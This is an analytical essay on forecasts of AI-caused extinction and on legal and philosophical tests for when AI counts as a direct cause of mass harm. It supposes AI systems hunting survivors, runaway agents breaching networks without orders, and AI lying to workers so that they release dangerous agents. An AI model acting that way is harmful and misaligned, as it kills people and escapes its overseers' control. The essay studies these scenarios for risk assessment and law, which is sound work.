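An AI that was trying to kill everyone could follow up its first attack by looking for survivors, changing its methods when one failed, and stopping people from rebuilding. Warheads and viruses can't do this. One team in the tournament, quoted by Hadshar, argued that nuclear weapons and pathogens could kill most people but would leave isolated groups that were increasingly hard to eradicate. Forecasters who were more worried about AI replied that it could develop technologies nobody has thought of yet.

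A catastrophe would also be evidence about the AI that caused it. If an AI had killed 800 million people, we would know that it could act on a huge scale, that its safeguards had failed, and that governments hadn't stopped it in time. All of this would make further killing more likely. We would learn much less from a nuclear war about whether the survivors were in danger, because the main weapons would already have gone off.

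Many forecasters doubted that an AI would bother to kill the last survivors. One team compared people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea to raccoons, which an AI at war with humanity would have no reason to exterminate. Another put the number of people in uncontacted tribes at about ten thousand, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. The counterargument is that an AI might kill them without hunting them. One team gave the example of an AI lowering the oxygen level of the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Isolation would give people little protection from this or from extreme heating of the planet.

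These arguments apply mainly to AI-driven attacks. If people used AI to start a pandemic, the pathogen would be no better at finding survivors than any other. The tournament's AI forecasts may cover both kinds of attack, depending on what forecasters counted as caused by AI. Suppose half of the AI catastrophes that superforecasters had in mind were wars or pandemics that AI had made worse, and that these had a 2% chance of ending in extinction. The other half would then need about a 34% chance for the overall figure to be 18%.

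### The direct question on Metaculus

Metaculus asks its users how likely an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, is to reduce the human population by at least 95%. As of October 2024 or later, the median answer from 226 forecasters was 68% and the mean was 60%. For catastrophes from "other risk", a category for causes without their own question, the figure was 22%.

This is a conditional forecast, so it avoids the problem with ratios of medians. But a 95% fall in population is much easier to reach than a fall to 5,000 people, so we would expect higher probabilities.

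The easier threshold probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Metaculus forecasts in September 2023 implied that a nuclear catastrophe had about a 2% chance of leading to a 95% fall in population, close to the tournament's ratio for a fall to 5,000 people. The figure was about 5% for engineered pathogens and 55% for AI. Metaculus users seem to have been particularly pessimistic about AI, rather than about catastrophes in general. Still, both groups thought an AI catastrophe was far more likely than a nuclear one to kill nearly everyone.

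### What forecasters have said since

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for events by 2030 that might change their minds. The worried group's median forecast for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The project counted an extremely long collapse of civilisation, as well as extinction, as an existential catastrophe.

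One of the main disagreements was whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. The groups also disagreed about how quickly AI would surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction in that time.

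In 2026 the Institute asked a new panel of experts about catastrophes under different rates of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity were:

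| By year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the 10% is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the panels had different members and the 2022 forecast didn't assume any particular rate of progress.

The 2026 survey also asked about catastrophes from any cause. With rapid progress, the experts' median forecast was a 15% chance by 2100, and the median share of the risk attributed to AI was about two-thirds. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. The Institute calculated these shares by dividing each respondent's AI forecast by the same person's total and then taking the median, which avoids the error in the example of the three forecasters. The same method could improve on the 18% and 25% from 2022, but the new results cover catastrophe,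 not extinction.

For now, an extinction forecast requires combining numbers from different groups. Multiplying the 10% for rapid progress by the 2022 experts' ratio of 25% gives 2.5%, and using the 2022 superforecasters' 18% instead gives 1.8%. Both results assume that people who disagree about many things would agree on how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction.

The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The comparable forecasts for the death of a tenth of humanity were 1% and 5%. Some respondents expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe reached that size. If they are right, a disaster large enough to count as catastrophic under US state laws could make a global one less likely.

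Other recent surveys use different thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the experts saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But the survey defined a catastrophic outcome as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm that is hard to measure, so a purely financial disaster could qualify.

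In a February 2026 survey of 59 people at a meeting on existential security, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. That is more than eight times the AI experts' 2022 forecast for extinction, but it also covers disempowerment, and people who attend such meetings are probably more worried than most.

The biggest change since the tournament is in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for experts.

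Faster progress probably raises the risk of extinction too. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median forecast of extinction caused by AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert forecast for AGI's arrival is 2050, if it arrives this century. However, the two surveys define AGI differently, and the later one asks when most panel members will agree that it exists.

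### Reasons to distrust the numbers

The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress does not clearly favour the experts' higher forecasts of extinction. When the Institute compared participants' accuracy on 38 questions with known answers, it found no significant correlation between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. That rule always gives human extinction a probability of zero, and its record would look perfect however high the risk was, because nobody would be left to record a failure.

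A different weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for predicting other people's opinions. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, but Hadshar explains that this was because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom already knew one another. The estimates also change a lot if we use only the best scorers. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimates for AI by 2100 were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction. The ratio of extinction to catastrophe was therefore about 5%, compared with 18% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 8%, compared with 25% for all AI experts, although that top fifth was only five people.

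Four months of discussion did little to reduce the disagreement between the two sides. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants may have looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions too distant for them ever to be embarrassed by a wrong answer. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that even skilled forecasters may have little ability to predict unprecedented events.

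Small differences in wording can change what an answer means. In one of its later surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to predict what other panel members would say, but presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. It corrected the report after readers noticed. Forecasts can also change quickly. On Metaculus, the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from about 3% in June 2022 to about 6% in September 2023.

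We won't be able to settle the matter soon either. No disaster in modern times has killed a tenth of humanity within five years, so we have no past cases from which to calculate how often such a disaster leads to extinction. The tournament's earliest extinction forecasts can be checked in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 0.0001% chance that AI would wipe out humanity by then, and AI experts gave 0.02%. Both groups were almost certain that humanity would survive, so if it does, we will learn practically nothing about which group to believe about 2100.

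## When is AI the direct cause of an attack, and when is it a distant link?

Anyone who estimates the chance of a catastrophe "caused by AI" has to decide what counts as causing it. Lawyers and philosophers have long had the same problem with human actions and have devised several tests. These tests give the same answer in simple cases, but they can give opposite answers when AI helps people who also make their own choices.

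The chatbot killings are one such case. A group gets a chatbot's help with part of its planning and does everything else itself. We can apply each test to this case and change the details to see which ones matter.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Under the but-for test, the chatbot's help is a cause if the killings would not have happened without it. If the group was stuck on a problem it could not have solved any other way, the help is a cause, but so are many other things. Abrams (2023) points out in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* that the test also counts the victim and every ancestor of the defendant as causes.

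Suppose another chatbot would have given the group the same help within an hour. The killings would have happened anyway, so the help was not necessary and, by that test, not a cause. The other chatbot is not a cause either, because nobody used it, even though the group needed help from somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a similar problem, in which two hunters independently shoot and kill the same person at the same moment. Neither shot was necessary for the death, but it seems clear that both hunters are responsible.

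The result also depends on how we describe the harm. If the group could have carried out the attack alone, but six months later, the chatbot's help is a cause of the killings in March but not of the group killing thousands of people at some point. A court would care about the people who died in March, while someone forecasting whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 could ignore the delay.

### How many attacks depend on AI?

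Nobody can rerun an attack without the chatbot to see what would have happened. But if we know how often similar attacks succeed with and without AI, we can estimate how many of the successes depend on it. Let p₁ be the success rate with AI and p₀ the rate without it. The share of successes that would not have happened without AI is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time without AI and 10% of the time with it. In 1,000 attempts with AI, 100 succeed, and 20 of these would have succeeded anyway. The other 80, or 80% of the successes, would not have happened without AI's help, even though people made every decision in these attacks.

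In a different kind of attack, AI agents carry out every step and succeed 10% of the time. People working without them would have succeeded 9.5% of the time. The share of successes that depends on AI is therefore (10 − 9.5)/10, or 5%.

AI is a distant link in the attacks that mostly depend on it, and it directly causes attacks that mostly don't. A description of who did what can show how directly AI caused an attack, but not how much difference AI made.

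Both calculations assume that AI never prevents a success, but a chatbot might give bad advice to a group that would have succeeded alone. If it ruined all 20 of the attempts that would have worked without it, then all 100 successes would depend on AI. The share of successes that depend on AI in the chatbot example is therefore between 80% and 100%.

The assumption matters much more for the agents, because they may succeed against different targets than people would have. If the two sets of successes didn't overlap at all, all 100 of the agents' successes would depend on AI, so the share that needed AI could be anything from 5% to 100%. The total number of successful attacks still rises by only five, from 95 to 100. That increase shows how much AI adds to the overall danger even without the assumption, but it doesn't show whether a particular attack needed AI.

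The formula also takes the number of attempts as fixed. Suppose half of the 1,000 groups that used a chatbot would never have tried without one. Of the other 500, 10 would have succeeded unaided, so 90 of the 100 successful attacks depend on AI, not 80.

Some American courts have used the same arithmetic in lawsuits over toxic chemicals. If exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease, more than half of the cases among exposed people would not have happened without it, and these courts have accepted this as evidence that a particular illness was "more likely than not" due to the chemical. By that standard, the chatbot's help in the first example was probably necessary to any given success, because it made success five times as likely. The agents raised the success rate by only about a twentieth, far short of doubling it.

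### Free choices in between

If every but-for cause carried responsibility, responsibility would have no limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor whose failure to prescribe an effective contraceptive leads to the birth of a child who later commits a murder. The victim would be alive without the doctor's mistake, but it would be absurd to hold the doctor responsible for the death. Lawyers therefore also ask whether a but-for cause is a proximate cause, which roughly means one close enough to the harm to make someone responsible.

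The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the best-known way of deciding this in their 1959 book on causation. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a law article about English criminal cases, quotes their rule that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first actor of criminal responsibility. The second person must intend to exploit the situation the first created, and must not be acting in concert with the first.

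In 2007 the House of Lords relied on this idea in the case of a man who prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The Lords decided that the supplier had not caused the death, because the user had made a voluntary and informed choice.

Under the rule, the chatbot's help in the chatbot killings is clearly a distant link, because the group knew what it was doing and chose to do it. The rule takes no account of how much the attack depended on that help, so the answer is the same whether the help was essential or the group could have found it elsewhere.

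The words "not acting in concert" are an important limit. Someone who knowingly helps a murderer can be guilty as an accomplice, even if the killer's free choice means the helper did not cause the death. Accomplice liability is unlikely to apply to the chatbot or its developer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, modern law holds only people and organisations responsible. A chatbot is neither, and its developer normally doesn't know about the plan.

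Hart and Honoré's rule is harder to apply when leaders launch missiles because an AI system wrongly reports an attack. Their decision is deliberate but not informed, because they are wrong about the most important fact. It may therefore not break the chain of causation, and the AI's error could be a direct cause of the war even though people fired every missile. An AI system that tricked laboratory workers into releasing something dangerous would be a direct cause for the same reason.

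The runaway agents broke into another firm's network without orders, so the company that deployed them might argue that the agents' choice interrupted the causal chain between its own conduct and the damage. This argument will probably fail until the law treats AI systems as responsible agents, because Hart and Honoré's rule is about the choices of responsible people.

### Where the rule fails

*Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that courts often reach sensible results that Hart and Honoré's rule can't explain. In one case, a woman poured acid over her former lover while he slept. After many months of constant pain, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is legal, and doctors gave him a lethal injection. His request was voluntary and carefully considered, as Belgian law requires, and the doctors acted freely. The trial judge ruled that the woman had no murder charge to answer. The Court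 of Appeal disagreed and said the jury should decide whether it was reasonably foreseeable that the man would end his life because of his injuries. The jury then acquitted her of murder but convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

It is also unclear what makes a choice free. The article points out that in the heroin case, the Lords treated an addict craving his next dose as a free agent, though many philosophers would consider such an addict a standard example of someone who is not free.

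A developer has a weaker case that its AI was only a distant link if foreseeability counts as well as free choice. Suppose a company's own tests show that its chatbot can help people plan mass killings, and the company releases it anyway. Hart and Honoré's rule would still treat the chatbot's help as a distant link because the killers chose freely, but a foreseeability test would count the company's knowledge against it.

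Abrams describes an American lawsuit that depended on this difference. Snapchat had a filter that let users record their speed on a photo or video. In 2015 a driver using it crashed into another car at 107 miles per hour and severely injured the man inside, who sued Snapchat. The trial court dismissed the claim, partly on the ground that the driver's own misconduct had broken the causal chain. The Georgia Supreme Court sent the case back, holding that the test was whether a prudent manufacturer would have foreseen an appreciable risk of harm. The case resembles one in which a chatbot answers a would-be killer, because in both a user's wrongful act comes between the software and the injury, though answering a killer is different from tempting people to speed.

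### Halpern and Pearl's actual causes

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that handles backups better than the but-for test does. It starts with a causal model, which is a list of variables and equations that describe how they affect one another. For the chatbot killings, let C be 1 if the chatbot helps and 0 if it doesn't. Let S be 1 if the same help is available from another source, and let K be 1 if the killings happen. If either source would be enough, the equation is

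K = max(C, S).

In the case with a second chatbot, C, S and K are all 1. Changing C to 0 leaves K at 1, so the but-for test identifies no cause.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out the definition with three conditions. In plain words, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other variables, possibly different from the real one, in which the outcome depends on the event. This setting must not produce the outcome's dependence by a side effect. With the event in place, the outcome must still occur, even if we return any of the variables on the path between them to their real values.
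3. The event contains nothing superfluous. A rock thrower's throw can cause a bottle to break, but the throw together with a sneeze can't.

To apply the second condition, we set S to 0, as if there were no other source. The killings then happen if and only if the chatbot helps. The chatbot's help is therefore an actual cause, although the killings would have happened without it.

Chockler and Halpern then measure how close the outcome came to depending on the event. The degree of responsibility is

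1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. If the group had no other source of help, N is 0 and the chatbot's degree of responsibility is 1. With one other source, N is 1 and the degree is one half. If nine other sources offered the same help, the degree would be one tenth.

These fractions can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of the harm. In an election that a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, each supporter has a degree of one sixth, because five others would have to switch sides before that supporter's vote could change the result. The fractions are not probabilities either, so we can't compare a degree of one half with the 80% and 5% from the numerical cases.

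The table compares the tests for four versions of the attack. In two versions, the group gives AI agents the aim and leaves the rest to them.

| Version | But-for test | Hart and Honoré's rule | Halpern–Pearl definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot helps; no other source of help | Cause | Distant link | Cause, degree 1 |
| Chatbot helps; one other source of the same help | Not a cause | Distant link | Cause, degree ½ |
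| Agents carry out the attack; the group couldn't | Cause | Direct cause | Cause, degree 1 |
| Agents carry out the attack; the group was ready to do it | Not a cause | Direct cause | Cause, degree ½ |

### How firm is the one half?

The figure of one half depends on the model. The simple model wrongly counts the source nobody used as an actual cause, with the same degree of responsibility as the chatbot. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same mistake in an example where two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, but a simple model also counts Billy's throw as a cause.

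We can correct this with another variable, U, which is 1 only if the group actually uses the other source. The group turns to it only if the chatbot refuses, so

U = S × (1 − C) and K = max(C, U).

The unused source is no longer a cause, but the chatbot's degree of responsibility rises to 1. U was actually 0, so keeping it at 0 doesn't count as a change, and the killings then depend on the chatbot alone. This means imagining that the chatbot refuses and the group doesn't bother to use the other available source. Chockler and Halpern allow analysts to exclude such unreasonable possibilities. If we exclude this one, we have to remove the other source instead, and the degree returns to one half.

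Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that two similar models can give different verdicts and sees this as an advantage. People who disagree can argue about which model better describes the world, as lawyers already do, rather than about the meaning of "cause". For an AI-assisted attack, they would have to argue about whether another source was as good as the AI and whether the attackers would have found it. A library book that an expert could use may not be a substitute for a chatbot that explains each step to a beginner.

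Many lawyers prefer a related test called NESS, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the harm. The chatbot's help, the group's determination and its equipment were together enough for the killings, and the determination and equipment would not have been enough without the help. The help is therefore a cause even if there was a backup. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics answer that we can say what is "sufficient" only where events follow reliable patterns, and that human decisions rarely do.

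### Blame and what the developer knew

Calculating a degree of responsibility requires knowing all the facts, but a developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has used it. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame accounts for this kind of uncertainty. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent considered possible, weighted by their probabilities.

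They illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of one tenth.

Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that its model will give killers help they can't get elsewhere, a 20% chance that it will give them help they could also get from one other source, and a 70% chance that no killer will use it. Its degree of blame for releasing the model is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ + 0.7 × 0, or 0.2. If the developer never considered the danger, its degree of blame is 0. Chockler and Halpern note that a lawyer could instead use the probabilities the developer should have known, such as those that proper testing would have revealed.

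This analysis does not settle whether an act was wrong, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives the agent could have chosen.

### Strong and weak causes

Under Halpern and Pearl's original definition of causation, a later free choice does not make an earlier event any less of a cause. If the group had no other source of help, its decision to kill and the chatbot's answer are both actual causes with a degree of responsibility of 1, though hardly anyone would treat the two as equal.

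In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock try to explain why some causes seem stronger than others by ranking possible situations from more to less normal. Normality includes both what usually happens and what people are supposed to do. An event is a stronger cause if the outcome would not have happened in a more normal situation.

Halpern and Hitchcock give an example in which Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Courts treat Anne as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he was malicious. Halpern and Hitchcock count her as a cause in both cases, but a stronger cause than Bob if he was careless and a weaker one if he was malicious. By the same reasoning, a developer who carelessly releases a dangerous model is a stronger cause of a disaster than the user if the user makes an honest mistake, and a weaker one if the user is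 a terrorist.

They also explain why causes seem to weaken along a chain. Suppose a match sets fire to rum on a ship, the ship burns, the insurer loses a fortune, and one of its executives kills himself. The match is a weak cause of the suicide because so many unusual circumstances were needed, including the rum, the insurance and the executive's mental state. The number of steps matters less than how unusual these circumstances are.

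This helps separate two of our cases. The chatbot's answer leads to mass death only if it reaches people who have both the desire and the means to kill thousands, and such people are very rare. The false alarm leads to war if it reaches a government ready to fire on warning. If governments routinely keep their forces in that state, the false alarm needs fewer unusual circumstances to do harm, so it is a stronger cause than the chatbot's answer, even though people make the final decision in both cases.

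### Is directness a fact or a choice?

Many philosophers and lawyers doubt that some causes are more direct than others. They think we single out causes when we want to explain something or blame someone. John Stuart Mill wrote in the nineteenth century that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that we have no right to call only one of them the cause. On this view, the cause of a fire includes the oxygen as well as the match.

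American judges have said much the same about proximate cause. Abrams quotes William Andrews, who wrote in his 1928 *Palsgraf* dissent of the point at which courts stop tracing causes, "This is not logic. It is practical politics." The American Law Institute's most recent general restatement of this part of the law largely replaces "proximate cause" with "scope of liability", because its drafters don't think these limits are about causes.

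Psychological experiments give the sceptics some support. In a study that Halpern and Hitchcock describe, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and none are left when she needs one. Only assistants are allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant. Both had done the same thing, so the difference came from the rule. A later replication, on a scale from 1 to 7, found a smaller difference. When the professor was also allowed to take pens, the assistant's average was higher, at 3.53 compared with 3.0 for the professor. People may likewise be quicker to say that a chatbot "caused" an attack if its developer broke a safety rule.

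Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws the opposite lesson from such research, arguing that it supports the principles of abnormality and choice that Hart and Honoré found in everyday thinking about causes. But this shows only that judges and ordinary people pick out causes in similar ways. Hart and Honoré went further, according to Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), and held that the difference between a cause and a mere condition is often a matter of fact, not legal policy.

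Abrams defends the idea that closeness is a fact by making it relative. Suppose one person leaves a knife on a desk and another uses it to stab someone. Leaving the knife contributed to the injury only through the stabbing, so the stabbing is closer to the injury. We can say this without a general standard of what is "close", just as we can say that New York is closer to Boston than Philadelphia is without deciding whether New York is close to Boston. Abrams thinks lawyers drew the wrong conclusion from Mill. The match and the oxygen work side by side, so neither is closer to the fire, but leaving the knife comes before the stabbing no matter whom we want to blame.

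In the chatbot killings, the group decides to kill, asks the chatbot for help, gets an answer and carries out the attack. The answer is a closer cause of the deaths than the decision, because the decision leads to them partly through the answer. The attack is closer still. Anyone who traces the chain should find the same order, whatever they think of AI companies.

Abrams accepts that the order of causes alone doesn't settle who is responsible. He starts at the injury and traces the causes backwards until he reaches someone who can take full responsibility. If the person with the knife is legally incompetent, a court moves on to the person who left it there. In the case of the runaway agents, a court would start with the agents, which can't be legally responsible, then move on to the company that deployed them and perhaps to the developer.

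Abrams's argument is convincing about the order of causes, but whether AI is a direct cause or a distant link also depends on whether a later choice was free. When leaders have a few minutes to react to a false alarm, whether their choice was free is partly a moral judgement. The sceptics are therefore right that the line is not purely factual, but it is not arbitrary either, because people who disagree about the false alarm can still agree on who did what, in what order and with what information.

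### How existing classifications fit together

Researchers have sorted AI risks in several ways that overlap with the distinction between direct and distant causes. Sienicki and Sienicki divide them into AI-driven, AI-enabled (in their narrower sense) and sociotechnical risks. The sociotechnical category includes risks that don't require anyone to intend harm, such as when many reasonable decisions within an organisation add up to an unsafe one, or when companies or states cut corners because they fear falling behind.

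Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed a similar division in a 2019 article. People usually sorted AI risks into accidents, in which a system fails, and misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this draws attention to the last step in a long chain of causes. They added a third category, structure, which covers how AI changes the incentives and pressures that people face. If better sensors made a country fear that it could lose its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, it might fire sooner in a crisis, without any misuse or malfunction.

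The AI Risk Repository, an MIT database, records whether a human or an AI causes each risk, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the system is deployed. The first version, from 2024, attributed about half of the risks to AI and about a third to humans.

Ord distinguishes existential risks from risk factors, which make existential catastrophe more likely by worsening other risks. His main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Such a war might not destroy humanity's future by itself, but it could lead countries to develop and use weapons that would.

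The table applies these classifications to our three cases. Ord's terms cover only existential risks, so in his column we assume much larger versions of the same events.

| Case | Sienicki and Sienicki | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | MIT repository | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot killings | AI-enabled | Misuse | Human, intentional, after deployment | Risk factor |
| Runaway agents | AI-driven | Accident | AI, intent unclear, after deployment | Risk |
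| False alarm | Sociotechnical | Accident with structural causes | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Risk factor |

None of these classifications separates direct causes from distant ones. "Misuse" covers both a group that asks a chatbot one question and a group that orders AI agents to carry out a whole attack. "Accident" covers both the runaway agents, which caused the damage directly, and the false alarm, where people fired the missiles. Only Ord's distinction depends on how much difference AI makes, since something that left the chance of catastrophe unchanged would not be a risk factor.

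The word "direct" can also mislead. Chin describes the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as having a direct pathway to harm, by which he means that the harm follows without feedback loops or knock-on effects. He also lists humans as the source of the risk. AI would still be a distant link in the causal chain, because a person chooses to release the weapon.

### Three questions for any case

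To classify a new case, it is useful to ask who set the attack's goal, who chose the method, and who took the final step.

| Case | Who set the aim? | Who chose the means? | Who took the last step? | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot killings | The group | The group, with AI's help | The group | Distant link |
| Agents attack on a group's orders | The group | AI | AI | Direct cause |
| Runaway agents | A company, which set a harmless task | AI | AI | Direct cause |
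| AI tricks workers into causing harm | AI | AI | Workers who don't know what they are doing | Direct cause |
| False alarm | Leaders who want to defend their country | The leaders | The leaders, acting on false information | Disputed |

The aim shows whether anyone wanted the harm. The group that sends agents to attack wanted it and the company with the runaway agents didn't, although the agents may do the same things in both cases. Whether people or the AI chose the means usually separates AI-assisted attacks from AI-driven ones. This can be a matter of degree, because a group that accepts every suggestion from a chatbot approves the means but doesn't really choose them.

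Whether AI is a direct cause usually depends on who took the last step, but what that person knew and whether they could have refused also matter. A technician who presses a button after an AI system has lied about what the button does has not made an informed choice. But if the technician knew the truth, the AI system is a distant link, even if it set the aim and planned everything up to that moment.

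## How do laws, company policies and forecasting questions class an indirect contribution?

Lawmakers and forecasters have to choose a causal test before any attack happens, and whether a billion deaths are attributed to AI can depend on a few words in a definition. Suppose a group asks an AI system for help designing a biological weapon and gets expert advice it could not have found elsewhere. The group then works without AI and releases the weapon eighteen months later, killing a billion people.

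In this eighteen-month case, the attack would not have happened without AI's help, so the help passes the but-for test. It is still a distant cause, because people freely chose to build and release the weapon. A billion deaths, about 12% of humanity, is enough to meet the threshold in every law discussed here and in every forecasting question except one, which requires the population to fall below 5,000. Under the laws and the remaining questions, whether the attack counts as AI's doing depends on how AI's part is described in each.

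### "Enabled" and "contributed" in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have covered harms "caused or materially enabled by" a large AI model. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which he signed, covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute to" deaths or damage.

Neither text defines "materially". In ordinary English, enabling an attack means making it possible, while contributing to one may only mean making it easier or quicker. If the group could have designed the same weapon alone in three years, AI's advice contributed to the attack but arguably didn't enable it. In the eighteen-month case the advice did both, so the case fits either wording.

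SB 53 uses a broader verb than SB 1047 but has a narrower list of what the model must have done. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, SB 1047 covered a model that gave people "precise instructions" as well as one that carried out the attack. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It therefore covers a model's indirect contribution to an attack with a biological weapon, but usually not to a cyberattack.

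The two texts also treat public information differently. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources "other than a covered model", which meant, roughly, a model that cost more than $100 million to train or a modified copy of one. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", which can be any broadly trained general-purpose model, however small. If a small free chatbot would have given the group the same advice, the developer could have relied on that fact under SB 1047, but it can't under SB 53.

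Under the but-for test, the developers of two equally helpful chatbots could each argue that the attackers would have succeeded by using the other one. SB 53 rules out this argument because it does not count other AI models among the alternatives available to the attackers.

SB 1047 also went further by covering harm from modified copies of a model, unless the modification took a very large amount of computing. If the group had retrained an openly released model with less computing than that to remove its safeguards, the copy's advice would still have counted.

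### What happened to New York's clause on human attackers

The first print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), from March 2025, had a clause on harm by "an intervening human actor". Such harm counted as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the actor to inflict it. The eighteen-month case easily meets this condition. So would a case in which AI raised the group's chance of success from 10% to 40%, even though the group might have succeeded without AI.

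New York State Senate bill 6953-B, the version that the legislature passed, set three stricter conditions. The developer's activities had to be "a substantial factor" in the harm. The attacker's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and it had to be something the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

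Courts have long experience with the first condition. Under California's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The Texas Supreme Court requires a substantial factor in addition to meeting the but-for test, so a careless person whose part in an accident was a mere "happenstance of place and time" is not liable, even if the accident would not have happened otherwise. New York's courts would apply their own law, but advice on how to design the weapon would probably be substantial under either the California or the Texas standard.

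The second condition is much harder to meet. If "probable" means more likely than not, hardly any mass killing would meet it. A developer that saw a 1 in 1,000 chance of its model helping with such an attack could foresee the attack, but wouldn't consider it probable. Lawyers also use "probable consequence" more loosely, for the kind of result that a reasonable person would expect. On that reading, the clause might apply to a company whose own tests had shown that its model could help people make weapons. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls New York's wording a narrower liability standard than California's.

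New York has since repealed the clause. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill after legislators accepted a rewrite based on California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The rewrite, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole article. It became law on March 27, 2026, according to the timeline in PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). The new definitions don't mention intervening human actors. As in California, a model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm through one of three kinds of conduct.

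The clause had protected developers, so removing it widened the definition. The eighteen-month case now qualifies if the risk was foreseeable and material, even if nobody would have called the attack probable.

But the definition now has weaker consequences. The 2025 text prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act has no such ban, and its definition mainly determines which risks developers have to assess, disclose and report. New York therefore widened the causal test but weakened the duties attached to it. Developers have less to fear from a wide test if it can't stop a release.

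The attacker's choice could still matter in a dispute. The New York State Senate kept a provision that lets large developers argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. Victims cannot sue under the Act, so their families would have to rely on other law, such as negligence. A court would then have to consider whether the developer should have foreseen what the group did.

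### "Directly or indirectly" in the European Union

The EU AI Act has the widest wording of the four laws. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms, including a person's death. The Act doesn't require AI's contribution to be material or substantial, or limit it to particular kinds of help.

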